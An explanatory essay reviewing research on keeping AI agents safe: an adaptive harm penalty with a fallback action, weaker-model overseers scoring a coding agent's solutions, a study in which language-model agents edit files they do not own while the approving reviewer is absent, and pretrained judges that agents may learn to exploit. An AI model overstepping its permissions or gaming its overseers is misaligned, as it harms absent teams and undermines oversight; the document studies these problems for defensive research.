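The agent chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ measures how useful it expects the action to be. After each action, the software observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer accepts and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. After 19 harmless actions, the weight returns to its value before the harm.

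The paper proves that, whatever situations the agent meets, its average loss over the first $t+1$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the fallback everywhere. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and $\lambda_0$ is 0, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000.

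The proof requires a fallback that never causes a loss, and a robot holding a heavy box may not have one. The software also has to observe the losses. Late reports only delay the guarantee, but consistent errors undermine it. If the robot's detector misses half of all breakages, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. Even when everything works, the method lowers the penalty after each run of harmless actions, so it may keep allowing harm at the accepted rate. According to the paper, the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

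In the main experiment, a coding agent produced three solutions to each of 300 software problems, and some of the most thorough solutions contained a security flaw. The fallback was the solution that had taken the least work, which was always free of such flaws. Ten copies of a weaker language model scored each solution after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system selected flawed solutions for 5.0% of the problems, compared with 55.0% when nothing restrained the agent. It solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always using the fallback and 29.0% for the unrestrained agent. The system therefore lost most of the stronger agent's advantage, which suggests that the scoring models often could not distinguish a flawed solution from a good one.

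The algorithm controls the rate of harm even when the overseers are poor, as long as their scores at least slightly distinguish the fallback from every other action. With poor overseers, the weight rises until the agent uses the fallback most of the time. The pretrained models determine how much useful work the agent can still do. They can also respond to problems that nobody listed, because they were told to flag anything suspicious and were not given particular flaws to look for.

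The paper also tests the method in a gridworld without a language model. The agent crosses a field inhabited by eight species, each with its own exactly calculated scorer. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In summer, the agent harmed 88 animals with a fixed weight and 61 with an adjustable one. In winter, the fixed-weight agent harmed fewer animals (19 against 55), but it waited for up to 33 steps at a time and visited only 19 squares, while the adjustable-weight agent visited 36. Automatic adjustment therefore doesn't need pretrained knowledge. In this version, however, the designers had to provide a scorer for every species, and impact measures were meant to make such a list unnecessary.

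*The Helpful Agent Problem* tests a penalty that is part of the agents' instructions and involves no training. Two language-model agents own different files in a shared software project. When the reviewer who should approve changes is unavailable, one agent often edits its own file as a favour to the other, which can break absent teams' services. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed in an absent team's service. The share of favours that caused harm fell to 24.1%. The agents also granted favours in fewer tasks, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the requesting agent's success rate fell by the same 7 percentage points. Overall, harm occurred in about 34% of tasks without the penalty and 17% with it.

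Agents under the penalty also received a running record of the damage, so the loss of points may not explain the whole improvement. In a separate condition, agents received automated reports of the failures but lost no points. When these reports identified the exact change responsible, only 20.7% of favours caused harm, and the agents granted favours in 87.0% of tasks. Information about consequences may therefore reduce harm without making agents less helpful, although these figures come from 20 runs per condition with a single language model.

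The danger signal in this study came from ordinary software tests, and pretrained knowledge helped the agents respond to it. In one case, an agent without the penalty raised a limit for every service in the project, while the agents with the penalty added a separate setting for the one service that needed it. An agent trained only by RL could receive the same test results but would have to discover this remedy by trial and error.

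### Could a language model judge an agent that has no language?

A developer might reply that the agent doesn't need to know what people care about, because a separate pretrained model could watch it and supply the reward, cost or penalty. This is technically possible. Gemini scores SIMA 2's attempts from video alone, and the overseers in Calibrated Collective Oversight need no explanation from the agent. The agent would still learn without human text, but its safety would depend on a model trained on such text.

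*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on simulated driving. The policy receives numerical measurements and does not process language. During training, the pretrained model CLIP measures how closely images of the scene match descriptions of good driving and of bad driving, such as a car about to hit a barrier. A match with good driving adds a small bonus to the reward, and a match with bad driving is meant to raise the fine for collisions.

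In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and did not clearly change in the middle one. The improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain, because repeating the training unchanged shifted the results by about 8 percentage points, and some of the cars may have become safer by driving less.

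Tetteh and Fleming also checked whether CLIP warned of crashes. On a racetrack, none of its scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision. The fine hardly responded to CLIP either. It used an average over a whole round of training, which would have hidden the timing of any warning. These results are a poor guide to what a stronger judge could do, because CLIP only matches images to descriptions. A current model that can analyse video might notice a car drifting towards a barrier, but the training method would still have to link that warning to the action that caused the drift.

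The judge would need to see the relevant part of the world and understand what it saw to protect people from a general agent. Seeing enough is easier to arrange in a simulator. But a judge familiar with ordinary homes might penalise an agent for throwing objects around in XLand, where this does no harm. Human text is an even less reliable guide to strategies that no person has tried. A judge might reject a useful discovery such as AlphaGo's 37th move, or approve a harmful strategy because nobody has described the danger.

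A large model may also take too long to check each movement of a robot. ShieldVLA avoids this by using the vision-language model only during training, so the finished robot runs without it. But an agent that keeps learning in the real world would need continued supervision, and a safe action to take while it waits for the result of each check.

The judge would also have to remain reliable against an agent that is, in effect, searching for the judge's mistakes. The frozen reward models in Atari failed to do this. A large pretrained model has much broader knowledge but still makes errors. Tayal and Nambi found that vision-language models with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored rare scenes unreliably, and a capable agent that explores widely would produce many such scenes.

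Researchers could test much of this in simulation. They could train an agent from scratch in XLand, with a language model as the judge and a separate record of harm hidden from both. They could then freeze the judge and train more capable agents against it. If the judge's scores kept rising while recorded harm increased, the agents would have learned to exploit the judge's errors.
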